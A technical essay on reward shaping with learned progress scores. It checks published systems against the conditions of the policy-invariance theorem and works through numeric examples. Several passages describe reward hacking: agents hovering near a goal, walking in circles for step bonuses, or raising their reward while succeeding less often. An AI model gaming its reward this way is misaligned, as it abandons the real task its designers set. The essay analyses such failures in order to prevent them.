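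Müller and Kudenko address this by making the potential grow exponentially with the score, using 32 to the power of the score in their experiments. At γ = 0.99 and with initial estimates of 0, any rise in the score of more than about 0.003 earns a positive reward, whether the arm has just set off or is almost touching the button. Any fall in the score earns a negative reward.

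## Whether learned language rewards meet the theorem's conditions

Policy invariance does not depend on the quality of the potential, so nobody has to prove that a learned score is accurate. But researchers do have to calculate the score and pay it out in a way that meets four conditions:

1. The potential depends only on the state. If the score depends on earlier events, the state has to include them.
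2. The terminal potential is zero.
3. If the progress model changes during training, each step still subtracts the same number that the previous step added.
4. The γ in the shaping formula is the γ that discounts the agent's rewards.

The conditions on the terminal potential, on changes to the model and on γ make the shaping rewards cancel over an episode. The condition on the state affects the speed of learning more than it affects the guarantee.

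### Scores that depend on past actions

LEARN's potential depends on the agent's past actions, not on the game screen. Climbing down a ladder earns a different shaping reward if the agent reached it after walking left than if it reached it after jumping around. The shaping reward is therefore not a function of the game state, so the theorem does not apply directly.

Goyal and colleagues solve this in an appendix by defining a new MDP whose states are pairs (s, g), where s is the game state and g lists how many times the agent has taken each action. An action changes s with the same probabilities as before and adds 1 to its own entry in g. The task reward still depends only on the game. The list has to contain counts because the current frequencies alone do not determine the next ones. For example, when half of the agent's actions have been LEFT, another LEFT raises that share to 2/3 if the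 agent had taken two actions and to 3/5 if it had taken four.

The next step is to show that the counts make no difference to the task. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return after action a in state s of the original game. Goyal and colleagues assign this number to action a in every pair (s, g), whatever g is. Optimal values have to satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

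where R is the task reward, E the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The assigned numbers satisfy it in the new MDP because g appears on neither side. A policy that is optimal in the original game is therefore also optimal in the new MDP, where it simply ignores the counts.

In the new MDP, g determines the frequencies, so the potential depends only on the state. The theorem therefore applies, and the same policy remains optimal with the language reward. Goyal and colleagues note that other optimal policies may depend on the counts. This dependence is harmless, because those policies use the counts only to choose between equally good actions.

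The intermediate potentials cancel along an episode, which gives the result more directly. They cancel whether they come from the game state, the action counts or a whole video. If the terminal potential is zero, shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount, the score before the first action.

This argument also covers policies that cannot see the counts, such as LEARN's, which Goyal and colleagues define as a function of the game state. The shaping reward preserves the ranking of all policies, including those of a network too small to represent an optimal one. The argument also applies to PixL2R, where Goyal and colleagues define the potential on the whole sequence of states so far.

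Hiding the history does make learning harder. PPO trains a second network to estimate the return from each state, and it reinforces an action when the outcome is better than this estimate. With shaping, the correct estimate is the ordinary value minus the current potential. Suppose the agent reaches the ladder with a potential of 0.4 in half of its episodes and −0.2 in the other half. The correct estimates differ by 0.6, but a network that receives only the game state can output only one number for both. If it outputs the average, it is wrong by 0.3 every time, a large error when the task reward is 1.

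Most of this error comes from what the agent did earlier and averages out over many episodes, but until then it makes good and bad actions harder to tell apart. Many PPO implementations also use the estimates in place of distant rewards, and errors in them can then make the wrong action look better for a while. Giving the second network the current score as an extra input would fix this, because subtracting that score is the only correction its estimates require.

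### The potential at the end of an episode

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that tasks with finite episodes need a terminal potential of zero. Otherwise, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains in the return.

Suppose a red button stands beside the green one, and pressing either ends the episode. The arm can press the red button at step 20, which the progress model scores at 0.8 because it closely resembles the instructed action. It can't press the green button, which scores 1, until step 100. The table gives the returns at γ = 0.99. It omits the potential of the starting state, which lowers both returns by the same amount.

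| | Red button, step 20 | Green button, step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted task reward | 0 | 0.37 |
| Leftover γ^T Φ(s_T) | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Total with shaping weight 1 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Total with shaping weight 2 | 1.31 | 1.10 |
| Total with zero terminal potential | 0 | 0.37 |

With a weight of 2, the best policy is to press the red button. The best policy changes at a weight of about 1.28, and if the red button scored 0.9 instead of 0.8, the two endings would be almost equal even at a weight of 1. Researchers tune this weight (λ in LEARN) to speed up learning, so a guarantee that fails above some unknown weight is of little use. If the terminal potential is zero, the last step subtracts the whole score the arm has built up, and the red button earns nothing at any weight.

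Goyal and colleagues do not state the terminal potential in either the LEARN paper or the PixL2R paper. In the LEARN paper, their proof does not cover episode endings, and they do not say whether anything besides reaching the goal ends an episode. In the PixL2R paper, they cite Grześ in support of policy invariance and limit episodes to 500 steps. If they used the network's score as the terminal potential there, a successful episode would end with a potential near 1, the training target for a complete matching video.

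The consequences depend on how episodes can end. If the arm's episodes end only with success or at the time limit, there is no red button to exploit, and the leftover term is mostly an extra bonus for success. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the agent can also die, and if death ends the episode, dying with a high score would earn a reward in the same way as the red button.

When an episode ends at a time limit, the right potential for its last state depends on why the limit exists. If the limit is part of the task, nothing after it counts, so the last state is terminal and needs a potential of zero. If researchers only interrupt the episode so that the arm can start again, the learning algorithm should add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. With shaping, that estimate is the last state's value without shaping minus Φ(s_T). Subtracting Φ(s_T) already cancels the leftover term, so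 the last state should keep its ordinary potential.

The leftover term returns if a program uses the ordinary potential but adds no estimate. Discounted to the start of a 500-step episode at γ = 0.99, the term is at most 0.007. But PPO learns from every step, and 20 steps before the limit the term can reach 0.82. The arm would then learn to have a high score when time runs out.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) appear to have overlooked this term in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. In their framework, a large language model (LLM) splits a task into subgoals and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one. They prove that using this rating as a potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged however wrong the rating is, but the proof assumes that episodes never end.

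They then test the result on an MDP with three states and γ = 0.9. The action "forward" moves the agent from s₀ to s₁ and then to s₂, where it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. The action "stay" gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to s₀. Without shaping, the best return is 0.9. With a potential of 1 for s₀ and s₁ and a terminal potential of 0, the best return should be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. They set the potential to 1 in every state, including s₂, and report 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. The 0.81 is the leftover term γ²Φ(s₂), which cannot vanish in a two-step episode, although Hounwanou and colleagues describe it as vanishing.

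The best policy stayed the same for all four potentials they tried. But their MDP has only one terminal state, so a positive leftover term only makes finishing more attractive, while a negative one can change the best policy. If Φ(s₂) is −2 and the other potentials are 0, going forward twice returns 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72, while moving back and forth between s₀ and s₁ forever returns about −0.47. The language model's scores are never negative, so this would not happen in the intended use, but the proposition covers every bounded potential.

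### A score that changes during training

LEARN and PixL2R stay fixed while the agent learns. Other systems keep training the progress model, since the agent reaches situations that the original data did not contain. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that policy invariance still holds if the formula uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there:

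F = γΦ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − Φ_t(s_t),

where Φ_t is the version of the potential in use at time t.

Suppose the arm moves above the green button and the model scores this position at 0.5. Before the next step, an update raises the score for the same position to 0.7. The next shaping reward must still subtract 0.5. If the program rescores the position, it subtracts 0.7 instead, and the arm's total reward is 0.2 too low (before discounting). If the update lowers the score to 0.3, rescoring makes the total 0.2 too high. To prevent both errors, the program can store each score when the arm arrives, or researchers can update the model only between episodes.

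Algorithms that learn from stored experience also need to recalculate old shaping rewards when the potential changes. Müller and Kudenko's vision-language method, VLM-PBRS, obtains 20 new image comparisons every 4,000 steps and continues training its potential on them. The agent learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), which draws individual steps at random from a memory of up to 200,000 steps. If one stored step ended at a position scored 0.5 and another started from the same position scored 0.7, the two scores would not cancel in the shaping rewards. Müller and Kudenko therefore recalculate all the stored shaping rewards after each update, so that the whole memory uses the same potential. The agent's value estimates still come partly from older versions of the potential, and they acknowledge that the changing rewards may slow convergence.

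Hounwanou and colleagues' formula has a similar mismatch even though their language model never changes. For a step from s to s′ with subgoal g, it pays

γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g).

If the agent completes g on arriving at s′, the next subgoal h becomes active, and the next step's reward subtracts Φ(s′, h) instead of Φ(s′, g). The difference between the two scores stays in the return. Suppose the arm's subgoals are "move above the green button" and "push down". When the arm reaches the position above the button, the score for the old subgoal may be 1 and the score for the new one 0.1. The return then includes a bonus of 0.9 for the switch.

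Hounwanou and colleagues argue that policy invariance does not depend on the rule for choosing subgoals, but with this formula it does. Replacing γΦ(s′, g) with γΦ(s′, h) whenever the subgoal changes would restore the cancellation. Their experiments do not show how much the error matters. They switched shaping off in their only reinforcement-learning test because scoring every step with a 14-billion-parameter model on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks.

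### Mismatched discount factors

Leaving γ out of the shaping formula changes the reward by a small amount at every step:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping. The rest is a reward for the raw score. With γ = 0.99 and a score of 0.8, this reward is only 0.008 per step, but if the arm hovers forever, the discounted rewards add up to 0.8.

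Leaving γ out of the shaping formula can change the best policy. Suppose the shaping weight is 2, the terminal potential is zero, and the arm is hovering over the green button with a score of 0.8. If the arm presses the button immediately, its return is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. Without γ, hovering returns 0 because the score never changes, so the arm does better by never pressing. With γ, hovering returns −0.016 per step, or −1.6 in total, so pressing is better by 1, the task reward.

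A similar reward appears when the shaping formula and the return use different discount factors. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) deliberately use different factors in *World Potential Model*. They train language models to carry out household tasks and science experiments in the text environments ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. For each task, a pretrained model uses one successful demonstration to write a list of milestones with values from 0 to 1. As the agent learns, another, fixed model judges which milestone it has reached, and that milestone's value is the potential.

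The shaping formula uses γ = 0.99, but the return discounts rewards by 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 per step. Each state between the first and the last therefore adds (0.99 − 0.9405)Φ, or about 0.05Φ, to the return before discounting. This is about five times the 0.01Φ that each state would add if the formula left out γ and the return were discounted by 0.99. Zhao and colleagues want the return to reflect when the agent made progress and whether it kept that progress, and they state that their method is not the policy-invariant form.

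The effect can be large enough to give a failed attempt a higher return than a successful one. For example, suppose two attempts each last 50 steps and start from a potential of 0. One reaches a milestone worth 0.8 at step 5, stays there and fails. The other reaches a milestone worth 0.4 at step 5, stays there and succeeds at step 50. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, the failure has a return of about 0.53 and the success about 0.34. If 0.99 were the only discount factor and the terminal potential were zero, the failure would have a return of 0 and the success 0.61. However, their algorithm calculates a return for every step, so the final action of the successful attempt still gets a high return of 1.59.

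In practice, Zhao and colleagues' milestone rewards led to higher success rates than GRPO, an algorithm that makes several attempts at a task and reinforces the better ones. Their version of GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit, based only on the final outcome. Milestone rewards did better for all three language models in both environments, by 5.08 percentage points on average over three runs each. The smallest gain was from 42.96% to 46.09% and the largest from 66.40% to 74.73%.

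This supports the use of progress scores, but it does not show whether giving up policy invariance helped. The GRPO agents had neither milestones from a demonstration nor separate credit for each step. A fairer test would keep the milestones and the per-step credit and use 0.99 throughout, but Zhao and colleagues used the extra factor of 0.95 in every experiment.

### Which systems meet all four conditions

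*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by using a language model only once, before training. GPT-4o writes a short Python program from a description of the task and the simulator's variables. The program splits the task into subtasks such as "Move to object" and "Grasp object", identifies the current one, and calculates overall progress from the positions of the robot and the objects. The system, PRM4RL, uses this progress as the potential and adds a bonus for success.

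The table compares the systems on the four conditions.

| System | Potential depends on | Terminal potential | Changes during training | Discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEARN | Past actions | Not stated | None | Same |
| PixL2R | All states so far | Not stated | None | Same |
| VLM-PBRS | Current image | Zero, but time limit unclear | Retrained, stored rewards recalculated | Same |
| PRM4RL | Current state | Not stated | None | Same |
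| Hounwanou and colleagues | State and subgoal | Not zero in their test | Mismatch when the subgoal changes | Same |
| World Potential Model | Whole interaction so far | 1 after success | None | 0.99 and 0.9405 |

The condition on the terminal potential is the most neglected. Zhang, Gao and colleagues reproduce the original proof for PRM4RL without mentioning this condition. Only Müller and Kudenko explicitly set the terminal potential to zero. But their episodes end only at a time limit, after 500 steps in Meta-World and 280 in a simulated kitchen, and they do not say whether they treat the last step as terminal.

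### Potential-based rewards compared with raw scores

Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested a version of PRM4RL that uses the progress itself as the reward at every step instead of using it as a potential. This version did much worse on simulated Meta-World tasks, with five runs per setting. Its success rate rose at first, but then the agent found ways to keep increasing its reward per episode while completing the task less often.

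This is expected from a raw score, since an agent that hovers at a progress of 0.8 can earn a return of almost 80 at γ = 0.99. But Zhang, Gao and colleagues do not say whether the raw-score version kept the success bonus. If they removed it, the agent lost its direct incentive to finish, and the comparison makes the raw score look worse than it is.

They also replaced the potential-based reward with the environment's hand-written dense reward, and performance dropped again. This is weaker evidence for the potential-based form, because the two rewards also measure different things.

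Müller and Kudenko provide a cleaner comparison, of VLM-PBRS with RL-VLM-F, which adds a similarly learned score directly to the sparse reward. For each task, the table gives the share of image comparisons that the vision-language model got right and the effect of each reward.

| Task | Correct comparisons | Raw score | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave | 75.3% | Helped | Helped |
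| Turn the burner knob | 70.2% | Interfered with learning | Helped |
| Flip the light switch | 60.4% | Interfered with learning | Helped |
| Press the button | 59.4% | Interfered with learning | Helped |
| Open the window | 54.7% | Helped | Helped |

The raw score helped with the window, where barely more than half of the comparisons were correct, but interfered with the burner knob, where 70% were correct. The share of correct comparisons is therefore a poor guide to whether a raw score is safe to use. The kind of mistakes the model makes probably matters more than the number. For opening a door and opening a drawer, the comparisons were no better than chance, but the potential-based reward still did slightly better than the sparse reward alone. The raw score could do worse than the sparse reward alone.

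Müller and Kudenko measured the discounted task reward instead of the success rate, which suits the question because the theorem is about preserving the policies that maximize this reward. But their tasks differ importantly from the running example because the agent earns a reward of 1 on every step while the object is in its goal position, so an arm that presses the button early and holds it down can earn this reward hundreds of times.

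According to the listed settings, the learned score lies between 0 and 1. With the raw score added, an arm that holds the button down receives at least 1 per step, and an arm that hovers receives at most 1. Hovering is rarely the best policy even under the raw score, yet the raw score still interfered with learning, probably by keeping the agent in high-scoring places before it had discovered the goal. A potential-based reward gives a small penalty for staying in such places, which encourages the agent to leave. If the task gave only a one-time reward for pressing the button, the raw score could also make hovering the best policy.

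## One-time bonuses for completed parts of an instruction

A progress model has to score every moment of an attempt, including moments unlike any in its training data. An alternative is to split the instruction into easier parts and give the agent a fixed bonus for completing each one. An agent told to "put the red ball next to the green key" has to go to the ball and later to the key. Recognising that the agent has reached the ball is easier than judging that it is 40% of the way through the task.

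Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh built ELLA (Exploration through Learned Language Abstraction, 2021) on this idea and tested it in the BabyAI grid world.

### Two classifiers

The researchers choose a family of simple instructions, such as "go to the red ball" and its variants for other objects. They train a termination classifier to predict whether the agent has just completed a given simple instruction. The classifier needs a lot of data, and they use 15,000 positive and negative pairs for each type of simple task.

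A relevance classifier learns during the agent's training to predict which simple instructions matter for the full one. When the agent completes a full instruction, the system records the simple instructions the agent completed along the way. The agent will have completed some of these by accident, for instance by bumping into a yellow box. If it later completes the same full instruction without touching the box, the system can drop the box instruction from the list. The classifier can thus learn that "pick up the yellow key" helps with "open the yellow door", although the full instruction doesn't mention a key.

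The agent earns a bonus λ for completing a relevant simple instruction, at most once per episode for each instruction. Repeating an instruction earns no further bonus, so the agent cannot exploit the bonus the way Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist exploited its reward by riding in circles.

### Taking the bonuses back after success

Even one-time bonuses could tempt the agent into a detour. ELLA therefore subtracts them from the last reward of a successful episode, which is called neutralisation. If the agent succeeds at step N, its last reward is

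r′_N = r_N − Σ γ^(t−N) λ,

where r_N is the task reward and the sum covers every step t at which the agent received a bonus.

Suppose γ is 0.99, the task reward is 1, and the agent earns a bonus of 0.1 at step 10 and succeeds at step 20. Ten steps of discounting multiply a reward by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. To cancel the bonus, the system has to subtract 0.1/0.904 ≈ 0.111 from the task reward, leaving about 0.889. The episode then has the same return as a 20-step success without bonuses, so a detour only delays the task reward.

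Neutralising every episode, whether or not it succeeded, would be a form of potential-based shaping. The potential would be the total of the bonuses paid so far, growing by a factor of 1/γ per step, so γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) would be 0 on every step without a bonus until the last. In the example, the potential is 0.111 after step 19, and the last step subtracts this amount from the reward and returns the potential to zero. The policy-invariance theorem would apply if the state includes the bonuses paid so far.

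But ELLA cancels the bonuses only in successful episodes. Mirchandani and colleagues reasoned that if failed episodes also lost their bonuses, they would all have a return of zero, and the bonuses might no longer speed up learning.

### How large the bonus can be

Since failed episodes keep their bonuses, λ has to be small enough that failing never pays better than succeeding. Let H be the maximum number of steps and |G_ℓ| the number of simple instructions. A success at the last possible moment has a return of γ^H r_H. A failed episode can earn each bonus once, so its return is at most λ|G_ℓ|. The failure is worth less if

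λ < γ^H r_H / |G_ℓ|.

In the PutNext-Room task, the agent must put one object next to another within H = 128 steps, and there are 36 simple instructions. BabyAI's reward for success at step t is 1 − 0.9t/H, which is 0.1 at the last step. The researchers multiplied all rewards by 20, so the last-step reward r_H is 2. With γ = 0.99, γ^H is about 0.276, and the bound is 0.276 × 2/36 ≈ 0.015, which matches the value they report. Without the scaling, the bound would be below 0.001.

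The bound is very conservative because a good agent finishes long before step 128 and only a few of the 36 instructions are relevant. If an optimal policy needs at most 40 steps, the same formula gives 0.27, and Mirchandani and colleagues used 0.25. For 100 steps, it gives 0.06, and they used 0.05.

On this task, a bonus of 0.015, the only value tested that required no assumption about the optimal policy, was too small to have much effect on learning speed. Intermediate values helped, but bonuses of 3, 5 and 10 distracted the agent from the full instruction and made learning unstable.

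### When success is uncertain

The bound compares individual episodes. If actions are deterministic and the agent knows the layout, a deterministic policy produces a single episode, so ranking episodes also ranks policies. But most policies succeed only some of the time, and comparing individual episodes can then give the wrong ranking of policies.

Take λ = 0.25 and suppose that every success comes at step 40, for a return of 9.62. Policy A succeeds in 50% of its episodes and earns no bonuses when it fails. Policy B succeeds in 49% and earns one bonus at step 10 of each failed episode, worth 0.25 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.226. Their expected returns are

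A: 0.50 × 9.62 = 4.81

B: 0.49 × 9.62 + 0.51 × 0.226 ≈ 4.83.

B scores higher under ELLA's reward, although it succeeds less often. With λ = 0.015, B would score lower, at 4.73, even if it collected two immediate bonuses in every failed episode. But the bound also allows failed episodes to be worth almost as much as successful ones, so with enough bonuses to collect early, a policy that never succeeds could score higher than one that succeeds 90% of the time.

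Mirchandani and colleagues claim policy invariance for states from which the task can be solved, but the agent may still fail from those states. In BabyAI the agent sees only part of its surroundings and the layout changes between episodes, so while it is still learning, it usually succeeds in some episodes and fails in others.

### Results on six tasks

The researchers compared ELLA with plain PPO and with LEARN, training each method three times per task.

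| Task | Example of a full instruction | Simple instructions | Learning with ELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutNext-Room | put the red ball next to the green key | go to | Faster |
| PutNext-Maze | the same, across two rooms | go to | Faster, with a larger relative gain |
| Unlock-Maze | open the yellow door (locked) | pick up | Faster |
| Open&Pick-Maze | open the yellow door and pick up the blue box | open, go to | Faster |
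| Combo-Maze | pick up the blue box | go to | No gain |
| Sequence-Maze | two tasks in a set order, such as picking up a key and then placing one box beside another | go to | Marginal gain |

ELLA helps most when the agent would rarely reach the task reward by accident. In Unlock-Maze, the agent has to find the key of the right colour before it can open the door, and a bonus for picking up that key helps it learn this step. Many Combo-Maze instructions need only one more action once the agent has reached the object, so the bonus arrives just before the task reward and adds little.

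Sequence-Maze has over 1.5 million possible instructions, compared with 300 to 1,500 in the other tasks. The agent rarely gets the same instruction twice, so the system has few chances to remove accidental entries from its lists. The lists grew longer during training, and the relevance classifier was less accurate than in PutNext-Maze. With three runs per method, the marginal gain could also be luck.

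The comparison with PPO does not account for the data needed to train the termination classifier. LEARN is also a weak baseline here because its action counts are not very informative when the layout varies.

### EAGER: questions made from the instruction

ELLA still needs someone to choose a suitable family of simple instructions. *EAGER* (Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2022) generates the parts automatically by hiding words in the instruction. From "press the green button", it would make two questions, "press the … button" and "press the green …". A network predicts each missing word from the agent's observations and actions so far. When a prediction is right, the agent earns λ times the network's confidence in it, and the system removes that question for the rest of the episode.

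The network could fill gaps by guessing. If the only button on the table is green, it can fill the first gap before the arm moves. Carta and colleagues therefore added "no answer" as a possible output and trained the network on questions that don't fit the recording. For example, if the agent puts a red box next to a blue ball, the right output for "take the red … next to the blue key" is "no answer". They favoured mismatched questions that share many words with the correct instruction, because these are harder to spot. They found no case of the network guessing from the start in about a hundred recordings where a guess was possible.

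The training data came from a program that solves BabyAI tasks, with 7,500 successful recordings for each of four task types. The researchers made the program take random actions in some recordings so that the network would also recognise clumsy behaviour. Agents learned faster with this network than with one trained only on clean solutions. A policy trained to imitate the recordings directly did not complete a single PutNextTo instruction, so the recordings were more useful for training the network to recognise behaviour than for imitation.

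EAGER also subtracts its bonuses after success. It limits λ with ELLA's formula, but uses the number of questions instead of the number of simple instructions. In the one-room PutNextTo task, there are four questions and H is 128. Carta and colleagues assumed that a trained agent needs at most 40 steps and set λ to 2.4. Without that assumption, the limit would be about 0.14.

Such a large bonus can penalise a slow agent for finishing. Suppose the agent picks up the red ball at step 50, and the network fills in "red" and "ball" with full confidence, which earns the agent 4.8. If it completes the instruction at step 100, the task reward is 5.9, but neutralisation subtracts 4.8/0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 7.9, so the last reward is −2.0. The agent would have a higher return if it never finished. The formula ensures only that a failure can't have a higher return than a success in 40 steps, and an agent that is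 still learning may take far longer.

In practice, EAGER's agents learned to finish their tasks. Carta and colleagues tested it on four tasks, with four runs per method, and report that it did better than ELLA on PutNextTo and Unlock. On the Sequence task, EAGER was slower at first because its network often returned no answer for short, erratic attempts. It overtook ELLA after about 150 million frames, and its lead grew after 650 million, when the agent began to succeed at instructions that contain "put next to".

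The evidence for the Unlock task is weaker than it appears. The average final reward was 0.890 for EAGER, 0.877 for ELLA and 0.875 for plain PPO. If all the agents succeed, EAGER's higher reward means that it finishes about two steps sooner than PPO. Carta and colleagues report a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻³¹ for the difference between EAGER and ELLA. Four runs per method cannot produce that value with the standard deviations they give. If those deviations describe variation between runs, the same test gives about 0.09. They may have counted many points on each learning curve as independent results.

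They also tested EAGER without neutralisation on the one-room PutNextTo task. The agent learned faster at first but then got stuck at a lower level of performance, which they attribute to the bonuses influencing the final policy. This result supports taking bonuses back after success. It does not show whether an agent should keep them after failure, because both versions let it keep them.

### Whether a failed attempt should keep its reward

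Full neutralisation gives every failed episode the same return, but the agent may still have some guidance. In Q-learning, a potential works like initial Q-values, so it can guide the agent before the first success. This guidance fades as the agent learns that the last step takes the reward away.

The objection is much stronger for algorithms that compare the totals of whole attempts. GRPO, for example, reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. If all the attempts in a group fail and have the same total, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. When the chance of success is p and a group contains G attempts, this happens with probability (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts per group, that is 66% of groups at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01.

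For this reason, in *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) deliberately give up policy invariance. They train language models on long computer tasks, such as building a clean database from months of messy sales records. A program generates each task from a hidden, correct solution, so it can compare the agent's files with that solution after every turn. The potential Φ is a weighted sum of the credit for each part of the task. No part gets more credit than the lowest-scoring part it depends on, so a correct total calculated from a wrong table gets none.

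The reward for a whole attempt is

R = (1 if the attempt passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 Φ(s_T),

where s_T is the final state of the files. The second term comes from adding up the changes in potential without discounting, starting from a potential of zero. Policy-invariant shaping would set the terminal potential to zero and remove this term. Hu and colleagues keep it so that failed attempts can still differ. When they measured 192 attempts at the database task, in 24 groups of eight, none passed, but the final progress varied within every group.

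Their training gives each turn credit for the rewards that follow it, so a zero terminal potential would not make all the numbers identical. In a failed attempt, each turn would receive −0.25 times the progress made before that turn. This amount depends only on earlier turns, so it would add noise without indicating whether the current turn helped.

The three approaches preserve different things.

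| Approach | Added to a success | Added to a failure | What stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full neutralisation | 0 | 0 | All policies keep their ranking |
| ELLA and EAGER | 0 | The bonuses earned | Successes keep their returns; failures are worth less than an optimal success if λ is within the bound |
| TEV | 0.25 | 0.25 times the final progress | Every success is worth more than every failure |

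In TEV, a success gives a reward of 1.25 and a failure gives at most 0.25, but the bonuses can still change the ranking of policies that sometimes fail. If one policy succeeds in 50% of its attempts and makes no progress in the others, its expected reward is 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625. A policy that succeeds in 49% of its attempts has a higher expected reward if its failures end with an average progress of more than about 0.10.

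Hu and colleagues calculate how far this can go. Let the less successful policy pass with probability p₁ and the better one with p₂. The reward favours the worse policy most when its failures are almost complete and the better policy's failures have achieved nothing. Even then, it can prefer the worse policy only if

p₂ − p₁ < 0.25(1 − p₁)/1.25 = 0.2(1 − p₁).

The gap therefore cannot exceed 20 percentage points. TEV does not guarantee invariance, but it gives stronger protection than ELLA's bound when success is uncertain, because it caps the reward for failure at a fifth of the reward for success.

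Hu and colleagues trained a language model with 9 billion parameters and evaluated it on 18 tasks, with five attempts at each. The model trained with TEV's reward did slightly better than the one trained only on success. It succeeded in 7% of attempts, compared with 6% for the other model, which had not improved from before training. It solved two tasks at least once, compared with one, and its average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.29 compared with 0.25. TEV's reward reduced computation more clearly, from 16.7 to 9.0 GPU-hours per training step, because it produced fewer groups of attempts with identical rewards, which the system discards and has to replace.

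None of the versions compared in the experiment combined the progress reward with a zero terminal potential. The experiment therefore supports rewarding progress, but it does not show whether giving up invariance helped.

Unlike LEARN and PixL2R, TEV uses a program that can check progress against a known solution. The researchers accepted a task only if 14 kinds of cheating, such as submitting empty files or copying the input, earned no progress. If a learned model scored progress instead, a failed attempt would also keep any reward the model gave by mistake. For example, if the model gave 0.8 for pressing the red button, an arm trained with TEV's formula would keep 0.2 for it in every episode.

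## How the form of the reward lets an agent exploit the score

TEV adds its progress reward only once per attempt. If the arm received the score at every step instead, it could get more reward from a mistaken score for the red button than from completing the task. An agent can exploit some formulas for turning a score into a reward even when the score is accurate.

### Four formulas for the same score

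Suppose the gripper is hovering over the green button. The progress model scores this position at 0.8, which is reasonable because only the press remains. Pressing the button earns the task reward of 1 and ends the episode. γ is 0.99 and the time limit is 100 steps. For simplicity, this example leaves out any extra reward for the final frame's score.

The simplest formula gives the arm the raw score at every step. Hovering for 100 steps then returns

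0.8 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/0.01 ≈ 51,

while pressing at once returns 1. Engineers can multiply the score by a small weight, but at a weight of 0.05, hovering still returns about 2.5. To see how small the weight would have to be, compare the gain and the cost of waiting one more step. Waiting earns 0.8 times the weight and reduces the value of the task reward by 0.01. It therefore pays at any weight above 0.0125, and the best policy is to hover for 99 steps and press at the last moment. An arm that has never pressed the button will simply hover.

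With potential-based shaping, each step of hovering earns 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008. If the terminal potential is zero, pressing at once returns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and hovering until time runs out returns −0.8. The difference equals the full task reward of 1, whatever weight the engineers choose.

The arm could also earn a reward only when the score exceeds its highest value so far in the episode, equal to the size of the increase. It earns 0.8 on the way to the button and nothing for hovering there, so it does better to press. Backing off and returning earns nothing either. But the arm keeps the 0.8 if it never presses, which can change the ranking of policies that sometimes fail. Suppose policy A presses the button in 50% of episodes and its failures reach a score of only 0.2. Policy B presses it in 45%, and its failures reach 0.8. Ignoring discounting, and counting 1.8 for a success, the expected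 returns are

A: 0.50 × 1.8 + 0.50 × 0.2 = 1.00

B: 0.45 × 1.8 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 1.25.

The less successful policy earns more total reward. Using the highest score so far as the potential, with γ in the formula and a terminal potential of zero, would restore policy invariance, because the last step would then cancel the progress reward given earlier.

Another option is a small fixed reward for every step on which the score is above a threshold, up to a cap. Suppose the arm earns 0.1 for each step with a score above 0.7, until it has collected 0.5. Its best policy is to hover for five steps, which returns 0.49, and then press, which adds 0.95. The cap limits the delay to five steps, but the arm keeps the 0.5 even if it fails the task, and it earns nothing for raising its score from 0 to 0.6.

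| Formula | Press at once | Hover for 100 steps | Best policy here | Optimal policies preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 51 | Hover 99 steps, then press | No |
| Raw score, weight 0.05 | 1 | 2.5 | Hover 99 steps, then press | No |
| Potential-based | 0.2 | −0.8 | Press at once | Yes |
| New highest score | 1 | 0 | Press at once | Not in general |
| Above 0.7, capped at 0.5 | 1 | 0.49 | Hover 5 steps, then press | No |

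### Hovering and circling with exact measurements

Agents have exploited formulas like these even when no learned score was involved. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026), a robot has to lift a cube. An early version of the reward depended on the cube's current height, which was measured correctly, but the agent hovered partway up and collected reward at every step without completing the lift. The researchers changed the formula to reward only new maximum heights.

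In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a large language model write reward functions in Python for tasks in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds, and used them to train agents with PPO. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One of the functions gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, like Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist, and completed the task in only about 5% of episodes. At their γ of 0.99, an agent that moves forward on three steps out of four collects a discounted reward of about 1.5 over a long episode, which is more than a task reward of 1.

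A one-time bonus for picking up the key could not have caused the circling, because the agent would earn it only once. The researchers made such bonuses possible by giving each reward function a memory that lasts for one episode. They caution that a one-time bonus can still change which route an agent prefers. A repeated bonus is more dangerous because it also favours prolonging an episode over finishing it. This argument is theoretical, but the circling agent fits it well.

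To catch faulty functions, Wang and colleagues trained each agent for 500 trial episodes and flagged the function if the mean reward was above 0.5 while the success rate was below 20%. The language model then revised each flagged function up to three times. On DoorKey-8×8, agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without shaping, 58.3% with the model's first function and 97.6% after revision, averaged over ten runs.

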